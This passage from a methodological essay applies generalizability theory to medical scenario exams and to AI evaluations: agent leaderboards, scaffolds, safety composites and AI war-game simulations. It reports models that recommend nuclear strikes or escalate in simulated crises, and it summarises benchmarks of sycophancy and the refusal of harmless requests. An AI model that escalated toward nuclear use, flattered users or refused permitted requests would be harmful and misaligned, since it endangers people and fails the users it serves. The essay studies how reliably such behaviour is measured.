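A planned list of scenarios prevents an unlucky test with six heart attacks and no bleeding, and it can also improve reliability. Suppose half the invented subject-by-scenario variance comes from subjects being better at some types of emergency than others, and the ten scenarios cover all ten types that matter. That half then counts as part of what the test measures, and the coefficient with one rater rises from 0.67 to 0.74. The gain in reliability depends on how much of the variance comes from this source. Almost none did in Solomon and Ferenchick's ECG exam, so a planned list would have improved coverage but hardly changed reliability.

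An examiner who chooses scenarios by severity might make shock a third of the test when it is only 2% of real emergencies. The average score then doesn't estimate average performance at work unless the examiner reweights it. Covering a list of emergency types also leaves less evidence about each one. If a candidate passes all 59 scenarios spread across ten types, each type has only about six, and passing six rules out only failure rates above 39% for that type.

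### One score or a profile

All these calculations treat variation in a subject's performance between scenarios as error. Somebody drawing up a hospital rota might object that this variation can reflect real differences in skill. If a doctor is excellent with bleeding and poor with allergic reactions, they need to know that, and a single score hides it. *Tailoring support following summative assessments* found medical students in this position, who had passed overall but fell below the minimum in some specialities.

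The objection is sound where the differences last, and the studies of repeated cases suggest that some do. But measuring these differences takes more scenarios than measuring the average. If half the invented subject-by-scenario variance is tied to the type of emergency, measuring a subject's relative strength in one type with a reliability of 0.7 takes six scenarios of that type, or 30 for a profile of five types. If only a tenth is, it takes 35 scenarios per type.

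Using a profile to make decisions is riskier than just reporting it. In *Combining Scores Based on Compensatory and Noncompensatory Scoring Rules*, Onishi (2018) compared two ways of deciding whether residents were ready to work unsupervised. The decisions had a reliability of 0.86 when four components were averaged, but 0.33 when residents had to pass all four, because a measurement error in any one component can change the result. If the errors are independent, a competent resident with a 90% chance of passing each component has a 66% chance of passing all four.

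Pell and colleagues' medical school used a milder rule: students had to reach the overall pass mark and also pass at least 60% of the stations. Two of the seven students who failed the full sequence had not passed enough stations. For most other purposes, it seems safer to base the decision on the average score and give the person tested the profile as feedback, with a standard error beside each part. A doctor who appears weak on allergic reactions can then do a few more scenarios of that kind before anyone changes the rota.

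## How stable AI model rankings are across tasks

People choosing an AI model often consult a leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, or scenarios. Many benchmarks now test agents, which use tools over many steps for work such as repairing software or finding information on the web. An agent needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another.

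The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to rank models or systems, meaning models combined with particular scaffolds. A company that will deploy a particular model with a particular scaffold wants to rank systems, so differences due to the scaffold are part of what it is measuring. If a company plans to build its own scaffold, it wants to rank models, and those differences are error. Tasks, benchmarks, runs and any LLM judges are conditions of measurement in both cases.

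### What changes when the subject is a model

Because models don't remember earlier runs, evaluators can repeat each task many times and separate lasting weaknesses from momentary lapses.

Few distinct models exist, which limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate the variance between them. Even if the evaluator knew every model's true average, the variance estimated from n models would have a relative standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)), assuming the averages are normally distributed. Extra tasks and runs cannot reduce this error, which is about 19% with 54 models and 63% with six.

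Models are also related to one another. The largest study discussed below includes 54 models, but it counts a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two. Both versions probably fail many of the same tasks, so the 54 provide less information than 54 unrelated models would. Including low-effort versions may also widen the range of ability, which makes the benchmark look more reliable than it would be for choosing among the best models.

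### When another run helps and when another task does

If every model does every task the same number of times, the relative error variance is

σ²(δ) = σ²(ps)/nₛ + σ²(run)/(nₛnₖ)

Here σ²(ps) is the model-by-task variance, σ²(run) is the variance between runs of the same task, nₛ is the number of tasks and nₖ is the number of runs of each task. Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

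*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Mélançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 simulated phone calls about airline bookings, healthcare staffing and IT support. An AI model played the caller, and each agent took every call five times. For four of the agents, the researchers divided the variance in task completion into components. A task counted as complete if the call left the database exactly as it should be.

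| Type of call | Between systems | System-by-scenario | Between runs | Scenarios needed for 0.8, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 3.3% | 11.5% | 57.9% | 85 |
| Healthcare staffing | 16.0% | 13.9% | 49.1% | 16 |
| IT support | 20.5% | 14.3% | 46.6% | 12 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. The remaining variance came from differences in scenario difficulty, which do not affect the ranking. Run-to-run noise was three to five times the system-by-scenario variance, though some of that noise may come from the simulated caller rather than the system.

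The airline calls need so many more scenarios mainly because the four systems were about equally good at them. With only four systems, that difference between the call types is itself very uncertain. Taking the airline figures at face value, these designs would have the following reliability:

| Airline scenarios | Runs of each | Calls per system | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
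| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 0.92 |

Fifty calls on fifty scenarios are as reliable as 250 calls on ten. If the total number of calls is fixed at B, the error variance is σ²(ps)/nₛ + σ²(run)/B, so the evaluator should use as many scenarios as possible and run each one once. Repeats become worthwhile when the existing scenarios run out or new ones are expensive to write. If writing a scenario costs as much as c runs, the earlier formula for questions per case also gives the best number of runs per scenario:

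nₖ = √(c × σ²(run)/σ²(ps))

For the airline calls, c = 20 gives ten runs per scenario. The evaluator can split the cost of writing a scenario among all the systems tested, so if a scenario costs as much to write as 200 runs and the evaluator tests ten systems on it, c is 20.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion for estimating one agent's average score. They calculate that if the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each.

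They also measured how consistently agents behaved, mostly by running each question 64 times. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in one agent's results that comes from differences between tasks. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation of 0.30, so most of the variation in its results came from repeating the same question. GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and an intraclass correlation of 0.63, so most of its variation came from some questions being harder than others.

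This correlation is calculated for one agent at a time, so it doesn't measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises, but some real improvements would fail that test. Suppose an agent always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A new version still always solves that 30% and now solves each of the others half the time. Accuracy rises from 30% to 65%, but the intraclass correlation falls from 1 to 0.23.

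A score's precision also depends on which tasks it is meant to describe. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish an agent's average on a fixed benchmark from its average on the wider population of tasks behind it. Suppose an agent gets half its answers right on 50 questions with 64 runs each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.6. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points for the average on those 50 questions, but 5.5 points for the average on the wider population. More runs could bring the first error close to zero but would barely reduce the second.

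### A steady total can hide unsteady tasks

A total score may barely change between runs even when individual results do. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked through 16 scenarios, each with both a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user. The researchers ran one system, based on GLM-5.1, five times. Its quality index, an average of automatic checks and LLM judges' scores, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the automatic checks every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

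The total is steady because lucky passes and unlucky failures mostly cancel out. A steady total is enough to rank systems by their average, but someone who needs the agent to succeed every time would care about the 16 unstable combinations. In the voice tests, the system with the highest average accuracy passed 50.4% of calls and had an estimated 21.7% chance of passing all five runs of a scenario. Another system passed 46.7% of calls but had an estimated 28.3% chance of passing all five. The intervals overlap, so these differences may not be real, but rankings by average and by consistency can disagree.

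### Ranking systems and ranking models

The most thorough study of agent leaderboards is *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 22 benchmarks and about 30,900 task attempts. Nearly all the attempts come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University. The data from these nine cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks. The other 13 benchmarks come from a smaller collection called the Harbor Index.

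For each of the nine main benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably the scores rank fixed systems and how reliably they rank the underlying models. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Reliability for models with unlimited tasks | Scaffolds needed for 0.7 with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
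| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 1 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 2 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 2 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 4 |
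| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 5 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 9 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 13 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems with a reliability of 0.935 or above. Fewer tasks would be enough for a reliability of 0.8. By the Spearman–Brown formula, Online-Mind2Web would need 33 tasks and each of the others 12 or fewer.

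Reliability for models is much lower, and the number of tasks explains little of this. USACO has nearly seven times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard but less than half the reliability. The largest increase in reliability from adding unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline.

The reason is the reliability ceiling described earlier, with scaffolds in place of raters and model-by-scaffold variance in place of subject-by-rater variance. A scaffold that suits one model better than another helps that model on every task. When the subjects being ranked are systems (a model plus its scaffold), this variance counts as a real difference between them, so the same scores can be reliable for ranking systems but unreliable for ranking models.

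Hardy and colleagues say that their ceilings reflect the two or three scaffolds in the data for each benchmark, but the figures appear to be for one scaffold. With one scaffold and many tasks, the reliability for models should roughly equal the agreement between rankings from two different scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the two figures are 0.148 and 0.151. The last column of the table is therefore based on the assumption that the published ceiling is for one scaffold.

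### How much evidence there is about scaffolds

The estimates of agreement between scaffolds are much less certain than the number of attempts suggests. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web, and from 0.631 to 0.947 even on CORE-Bench Hard.

On USACO, 13 models appear in only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model was tested with both scaffolds, which is too few to show whether changing the scaffold changes the ranking. The low reliability of 0.375 partly reflects this lack of data, and the estimate of four scaffolds is little more than a guess. SWE-bench Verified Mini has the same problem, with 24 models in 26 combinations. The low figure for Online-Mind2Web is better supported, because ten of its 13 models were tested with both scaffolds.

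The reliability for systems may also be somewhat too high, because average differences between scaffolds count as signal, and two or three scaffolds are too few to estimate those differences well.

Hardy and colleagues calculated all these figures on the log-odds scale, where an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. This matters most for SciCode, where every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. The reliability of its ranking by published percentages is probably below 0.811. In a separate analysis, they found that the dependability of percentage scores was even lower, and close to zero for several benchmarks. The result of applying a rule such as "restrict any model that scores above 60%" would therefore depend heavily on which tasks and scaffold the evaluator used.

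AgentLens tested three related Claude models with two scaffolds, one made by the researchers' company and the other Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | Company's scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 58.2 | 63.6 |

The two scaffolds have the same average, but Opus scored about five points higher with one and Haiku about five points higher with the other. Both gaps are large compared with the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.94 for GLM-5.1. The order of the models did not change because they were about ten points apart to begin with, but two models only three points apart could easily have swapped places.

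A model's score can also depend on the service that runs it. With the same scaffold, GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on the researchers' own computers and 60.6 through an outside provider. Kimi K2.6 came last with 28.1, mostly because of a fault in how the provider passed its instructions to the tools.

### Why more benchmarks help more than more tasks

A model may also be better at one kind of work than another. To measure this, Hardy and colleagues analysed the nine main benchmarks together. The variances in the table are the squares of their published standard deviations. The table compares two ways of allocating 450 attempts per model with one scaffold.

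| Source of variance | Variance | One benchmark, 450 tasks | Nine benchmarks, 50 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 0.61 | Signal | Signal |
| Model-by-scaffold | 0.13 | ÷ 1 | ÷ 1 |
| Model-by-benchmark | 0.27 | ÷ 1 | ÷ 9 |
| Model-by-benchmark-by-scaffold | 0.30 | ÷ 1 | ÷ 9 |
| Model-by-task | 0.77 | ÷ 450 | ÷ 450 |
| Residual | 3.29 | ÷ 450 | ÷ 450 |
| **Generalizability coefficient** | | **0.46** | **0.75** |

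These results are close to the published projections of about 0.44 and 0.75. The last two variances in the table are the largest, but they hardly affect either result because they are averaged over 450 tasks. Nearly all the remaining error on one benchmark comes from the benchmark and the scaffold, so unlimited tasks on that benchmark would raise the coefficient only from 0.461 to 0.464.

If each model did 25 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks, once with each of two scaffolds, it would still make 450 attempts, but the coefficient would rise further, from 0.75 to 0.83.

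Spreading the tasks across benchmarks also saves money. The full set of evaluations on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. When they drew random subsets of 15 existing tasks per benchmark, the ranking correlated at 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, and the top model was the same 83% of the time. These results are a little too favourable because the subsets are part of the full data and use the same scaffolds.

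The projection of 0.75 depends on separating the advantage a scaffold gives a model on every benchmark from the advantage it gives on only one. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the data provide little basis for separating the two. If the two variances were swapped, with 0.30 for the general advantage and 0.13 for the specific one, the projection for nine benchmarks would be 0.63, still well above the result for one benchmark.

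The benefit also depends on which benchmarks the evaluator adds. Hardy and colleagues found that removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered reliability more than removing any other benchmark. CORE-Bench Hard separates models unusually well, particularly with the scaffold built for it. Adding nine benchmarks on which all models do about equally badly would not improve reliability much.

To test the pooled ranking on new material, the researchers compared it with four outside benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The average τ was 0.79 for the model estimates from the joint analysis and 0.46 for simple averages of benchmark scores. The estimates agreed with all four benchmarks more closely than the simple averages did, but three of the comparisons had only six or seven models, and none of the differences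 is statistically clear on its own.

### One safety score from four benchmarks

Safety tests have the same problem, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied it with far more attempts per model. Six models produced 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks for social bias, untruthfulness, refusing harmless requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds.

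A composite safety score had a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. If benchmarks are the main source of error, an evaluator would need 28 benchmarks like these to reach a reliability of 0.7, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Two would be enough if the true reliability were at the top of the interval, but no number would be enough if it were 0.

The interval is so wide because reliability depends on how much models differ, and five or six models are too few to estimate that precisely. Sixty thousand answers make each model's score precise, but even if the averages were measured perfectly, the true variance between models could plausibly be 0.4 to 6 times the estimate from six models, or up to 8 times the estimate from five. The result is a good reason not to base a release decision on one composite score, but it does not show that safety scores are generally unreliable.

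Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. Scaffolds can still affect rankings considerably, because the 0.5% reflects their average effect, and opposite effects on different models cancel out in an average. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer. On the sycophancy benchmark, it lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. This changed the gap between the two models by 35.6 points, almost as much as the range between the best and worst models when they answered directly (11% to 49%).

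Part of the cause was that map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing on the question, so the copies answered an open-ended question instead. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between these formats, along with the scoring method each requires, typically moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, so it is hard to say how much of the 35.6 points reflects a real change in the models' behaviour.

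A low composite reliability may also mean that safety is not a single quality, since a model can be unbiased and still flatter its users. If an evaluator cares about exactly these four qualities, the benchmarks are fixed conditions, and a model's strengths and weaknesses on each benchmark count as signal. Four separate scores would then be more useful than their average.

### Where case specificity is strong and where it is weak

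AI models show case specificity most clearly between different kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues published Kendall's τ for every pair of their nine main benchmarks. The average of the 36 values is 0.22, and four are negative. At that average, ignoring ties, two models chosen at random would be in the same order on two benchmarks about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Noise and differences in scaffolds cause some of the disagreement, so the models' abilities are probably more consistent than their rankings.

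The strength of case specificity is harder to estimate within a single benchmark. In the pooled analysis, the model-by-task variance is 1.3 times the variance between models, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 times in the study of anaesthesiologists by Sinz and colleagues. But when Hardy and colleagues fitted the same kind of statistical model with a faster method, the ratio was only about 0.1. Most AI models attempted each task only once or twice, so it is hard to tell a lasting weakness on a task from bad luck. The faster method can also shrink small variances towards zero when data are sparse. This uncertainty would matter a great deal for a test with only five tasks, but it hardly affects rankings based on hundreds.

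The voice tests give better evidence because they repeated every call. For task completion, the system-by-scenario variance was 0.7 times the variance between systems for IT support, 0.9 times for healthcare staffing and 3.5 times for airline calls. The system-by-scenario variance was statistically significant for all 22 combinations of measure and call type that the researchers checked, so some scenarios were harder for one system than for another in ways that run-to-run luck doesn't explain.

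Case specificity was weakest for turn-taking, which is the ability to respond without interrupting or leaving long silences. Differences between systems accounted for 63% to 73% of the variance, and the system-by-scenario component for less than 5%. Timing depends largely on how a system is built. Systems that process speech directly scored 0.82 to 0.83, while those that convert it to text and back scored 0.28 to 0.58. A system that is slow to answer about a cancelled flight will probably also be slow about a lost password. Ranking the four systems on turn-taking with a reliability of 0.8 would take three airline calls, compared with 85 for task completion.

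## Scenario counts in AI crisis simulations

AI crisis simulations can produce hundreds of thousands of answers from a small number of crises. The table lists scenarios separately from variants and repetitions for three evaluations from 2026. A variant is the same crisis with a detail changed, such as the country the model advises.

| Evaluation | Distinct scenarios | Variants | Repetition | Models | Total |
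|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, all topics | 151 | 9,514 prompts | 5 runs of each | 8 | 380,560 answers |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation only | 76 | 5,916 prompts | 5 runs of each | 8 | 236,640 answers |
| Payne | 7 | None | 21 games, or 3 per scenario on average | 3 | 329 turns |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | 1 | 12 prompts (3 balances of power in 4 languages) | 30 runs of each | 9 | 3,240 decisions |

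Even seven may be generous for Payne, because two of the scenarios are the same crisis with the two states' roles exchanged.

Research using AI crisis simulations grew rapidly in 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models act for invented countries in war games. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The crises included invasions and cyberattacks, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

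Jensen and colleagues summarise two other studies from that year. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China war game, and that changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

Some newer tests use existing exercises or study one crisis closely. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses exercises designed for training people, which cover crises in the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and a US wildfire. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) studies a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt framed the situation around coercion. This is good evidence that the framing matters in that dispute, but testing more models on it would not show whether the framing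 matters in other disputes.

### A 3–3 record that hides a reversal

In each turn of Payne's games, the two rival leaders choose at the same time from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The leader who takes the more forceful action usually gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. Each model played six games against each of its two rivals and one against itself.

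Claude Sonnet 4 won all three games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. Their equal totals alone would suggest that they were equally good.

| Model | Share of games won without a deadline | Share won with a deadline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The models' averages are identical, so all the variation in the table is model-by-scenario variance. The calculation used for the five anaesthesiologists gives a mean square of 0 for models and 1 for the remainders. The estimated variance between models is therefore (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5, which means there is no detectable lasting difference between them.

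The models' behaviour gives some reason to take the reversal seriously. Payne's scale puts a limited nuclear strike at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one, while Claude's stayed around 850 in both.

### What so few games cannot establish

If deadlines made no difference and the two models still won three games each, chance would produce a complete reversal one time in ten. Payne's study also included three pairs of models, any of which could have shown this pattern.

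An inconsistency in the results could weaken the evidence further. A footnote describes Claude beating GPT-5.2 in a game with a deadline, but the results table lists no such win. If the footnote is right, Claude's record with deadlines was 1–2, and a difference at least that large between the two conditions would arise by chance 40% of the time.

The games also don't show that deadlines caused the change. No scenario on Payne's list appears both with and without a deadline, and the prompts differ in other ways. One deadline scenario tells the leaders that survival requires decisive nuclear action, and another warns that their regime faces destruction. Payne acknowledges this problem but argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the scenarios' content to explain the shift. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, which escalated further in all four deadline scenarios, but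 playing the same scenarios with and without a deadline would be a much better test.

Luck also affects individual games, so another run of the same game could end differently. At the nuclear levels, each action has a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident intensified a less extreme choice.

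GPT-5.2 won none of its four games against other models when there was no deadline and six of eight when there was one. But its opponents also changed, with Claude accounting for three of the four games without a deadline and three of the eight with one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from facing Gemini 3 Flash more often.

There were 18 games between different models, but three pairs of models and seven scenarios make 21 combinations. At least three combinations therefore had no game, and there were too few repeats to tell whether a model was consistently weak in a scenario or just unlucky. The tournament would need 420 games for every pair to play every scenario with and without a deadline, on both sides, and five times in each arrangement. That would remove much of the uncertainty about these seven scenarios, but not about how the models would perform in other scenarios.

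A few games can still reveal a danger. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, which is enough to show that it can happen. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that war games can expose failures but cannot show that an AI system is safe enough for consequential use.

Payne also found that no model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions in about 650 decisions, but those decisions came from only seven scenarios. By the zero-failure formula, up to 35% of similar scenarios could still lead a model to concede.

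### Thirty runs of one crisis

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* takes the opposite approach and runs a single crisis many times. The model advises a country that can destroy its rival without risk of retaliation. The crisis has three versions, in which the model's side is losing, level or winning. The table shows how often three Claude models launched when the prompt was in English.

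| Situation of the model's side | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 90% | 97% | 10% |
| Level | 0% | 93% | 33% |
| Winning comfortably | 0% | 40% | 7% |

Opus launched far more often than Haiku when losing, but Haiku launched more often when the sides were level. With 30 runs of each prompt, a gap as large as the one in the level version would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This reversal is much better established than the one in Payne's games, but it comes from one invented dispute with unusual rules.

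Small changes to the prompt also affected how often Sonnet launched. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was winning, an added instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. Thirty runs measure the launch rate for one prompt fairly well, but a slightly different prompt can produce a very different rate.

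GPT-5.2 was tested in all three evaluations, with different results in each. It launched in every English run of this crisis, even when it was already winning. In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, it chose nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000. The rules and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison, but any one of these results alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

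### When models look alike

Of the three evaluations, the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has by far the most scenarios. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents it as part of an effort to evaluate models before they inform real decisions. The benchmark covers crisis escalation, arms control, non-proliferation (stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons) and proliferation (whether to build them). The researchers compared eight models, testing all 28 pairs for differences in their answers.

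| Topic | Scenarios | Prompts | Pairs that differed significantly | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | 5,916 | 27 of 28 | 43% |
| Arms control | 25 | 1,341 | 10 of 28 | 65% |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | 1,404 | 5 of 28 | 63% |
| Proliferation | 25 | 853 | 0 of 28 | 99% |

Escalation has three times as many scenarios as each of the other three topics, which makes real differences easier to detect. But the number of scenarios cannot explain why the results for those three were 10, 5 and 0.

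On proliferation, every model advised against building nuclear weapons about 99% of the time or more, so more scenarios of the same kind would hardly separate them. The questions may have been too easy, like the rehearsed emergencies that all eighteen Boeing 747 pilots handled correctly. Each proliferation prompt also included a sentence about officials' views, such as a concern about violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without a version that omits this sentence, nobody can tell how much it influenced the answers.

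In arms control, the number of scenarios probably matters more. The share of answers that refused cooperation ranged from 41% for ERNIE to 72% for GLM. If the ten significant pairs are the ten with the largest gaps, the test could detect gaps of about 16.5 percentage points. With 76 scenarios instead of 25, it could detect gaps of about 9.5 points, and 16 pairs would exceed that threshold. By this rough estimate, the smaller number of scenarios explains about a third of the difference between 10 and 27 significant pairs.

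Researchers could check this with the released data by repeatedly drawing 25 escalation scenarios at random and rerunning the 28 comparisons. If only about ten pairs usually differed, the larger number of scenarios would explain most of the contrast with arms control. If about 25 still differed, the models would really be less alike on escalation than on arms control.

A G study would answer the question more directly. For escalation, it could score each answer 1 if it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use and 0 otherwise, then estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between models, from models responding differently to different scenarios, and from acting states, added sentences and runs. Repeating the analysis for each topic with a suitable score would show where the models differ most. Using fewer scenarios makes these estimates less precise but does not systematically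 make the models look more alike.

The G study would also show whether the benchmark can rank models reliably, which the 27 significant differences do not establish. The eight models' rates of choosing a nuclear option have a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. With 76 scenarios, the ranking has a reliability of at least 0.8 if the model-by-scenario standard deviation, including residual noise, is at most about 20 points. At that limit, seven scenarios would give a reliability of only 0.27.

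The low agreement between runs is a smaller problem for the ranking. A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it in all five runs only 44% of the time. Agreement is also less likely with the five options in escalation than with the two in arms control. But on 24% of escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which would matter a great deal to someone who ran the prompt only once.

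### Why variants are not new scenarios

In one of the benchmark's scenarios, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The researchers can make the country the United States or Pakistan, and can add a sentence saying that some officials favour a nuclear strike. Every version tests how the model responds to an attack on the arsenal. A model that treats such attacks as grounds for a nuclear threat will probably make that threat in many versions.

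Variants of a scenario are useful for measuring the effect of the details that change. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. But variants add little information about how a model would respond to other crises, such as a naval blockade or a false missile warning.

A version of the formula for the effective number of judges shows how many independent prompts would give the same precision:

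Effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ICC)

N is the total number of prompts, and m is the number of prompts per scenario. ICC is the intraclass correlation between a model's answers to variants of the same scenario.

The benchmark has 9,514 prompts from 151 scenarios, or about 63 per scenario. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 62 × 0.5 = 32, so the prompts give about as much information as 300 independent ones. The table gives the result for other correlations.

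| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Largest possible with unlimited variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,320 | 3,020 |
| 0.2 | 710 | 755 |
| 0.5 | 297 | 302 |
| 0.8 | 188 | 189 |

With a correlation of 0.5, unlimited variants of the 151 scenarios would add the equivalent of only five more prompts. Writing 151 new scenarios with the same number of variants would double the effective sample size.

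Correlation among prompts makes a score less precise than it appears. Suppose a model chooses a nuclear option in 15% of its answers to the 5,916 escalation prompts. If the prompts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much precision as about 150 independent prompts, and the margin is 5.7 points.

These figures are illustrative because the correlation is assumed and the formula assumes that every scenario has the same number of variants. When two models answer the same prompts, the margin for comparing them depends on how much the gap between them varies from scenario to scenario, so it may be smaller. Jensen and colleagues avoid the main mistake by weighting scenarios equally and resampling whole scenarios to calculate their confidence intervals.

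The scenarios may not be fully independent, since the same two experts wrote all 151. The researchers acknowledge that the experts' national and institutional backgrounds may have influenced what the scenarios cover. Repeating the evaluation with scenarios by other experts would test whether the results depend on who wrote them.

### A tendency to escalate and good judgement

A reliable measure of how often a model escalates would still not show whether its judgement is good. ERNIE chose a nuclear option in 8% of its answers and GLM in 23%. ERNIE is better only if GLM's extra nuclear choices were mistakes, and the benchmark has no correct answers to check them against. Some of the differences between countries may be appropriate. For example, Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

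Consistency doesn't settle the question either. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation and the most likely to choose nuclear use.

Winning is a clearer but questionable standard. Payne's rules on territory partly reward a willingness to escalate, and in the Japanese-prompt study, launching always wins. A model that refuses to destroy a defenceless country therefore does worse under the game's rules, though most people would say it made the better decision. For this reason, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* compares launch rates without treating any as correct.

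Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers, which could serve as a standard for scoring. Experts may disagree sharply, so a test would need many of them, and it would be fairer to grade models only on scenarios where most experts agree. Graders could also assess how the model reached its decision, such as whether it questioned a doubtful warning or left the opponent a way to back down, but this would reintroduce rater error.

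The answer format also affects what a test can measure. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of answers on the other topics. On the arms control questions, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation, which the original questions did not offer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that using a model's answers to scenarios to predict an AI agent's behaviour assumes that the answers carry over to a model working inside a scaffold, and that the agent's behaviour carries over from one situation to another. More scenarios can help test the second assumption, but checking the first requires testing working agents.

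### What a report should disclose

Jensen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report agreement between runs, vary the acting state, randomise the order of options, count refusals and failures, and explain how they built the scenarios. Readers also need the details below to judge how far a score generalises.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Numbers of scenarios, variants and runs, given separately | A large total can come from very few crises |
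| Who wrote the scenarios and how they chose them | The results may not apply to crises outside the writers' experience |
| Which models faced which scenarios, opponents and conditions | A change in score may come from a change in the test |
| Results for each scenario | An average can hide a complete reversal |
| Variance components, or the data needed to estimate them | Other researchers can calculate how many scenarios a reliable score needs |
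| How the confidence intervals treat variants and runs | Treating them as independent makes a score look too precise |
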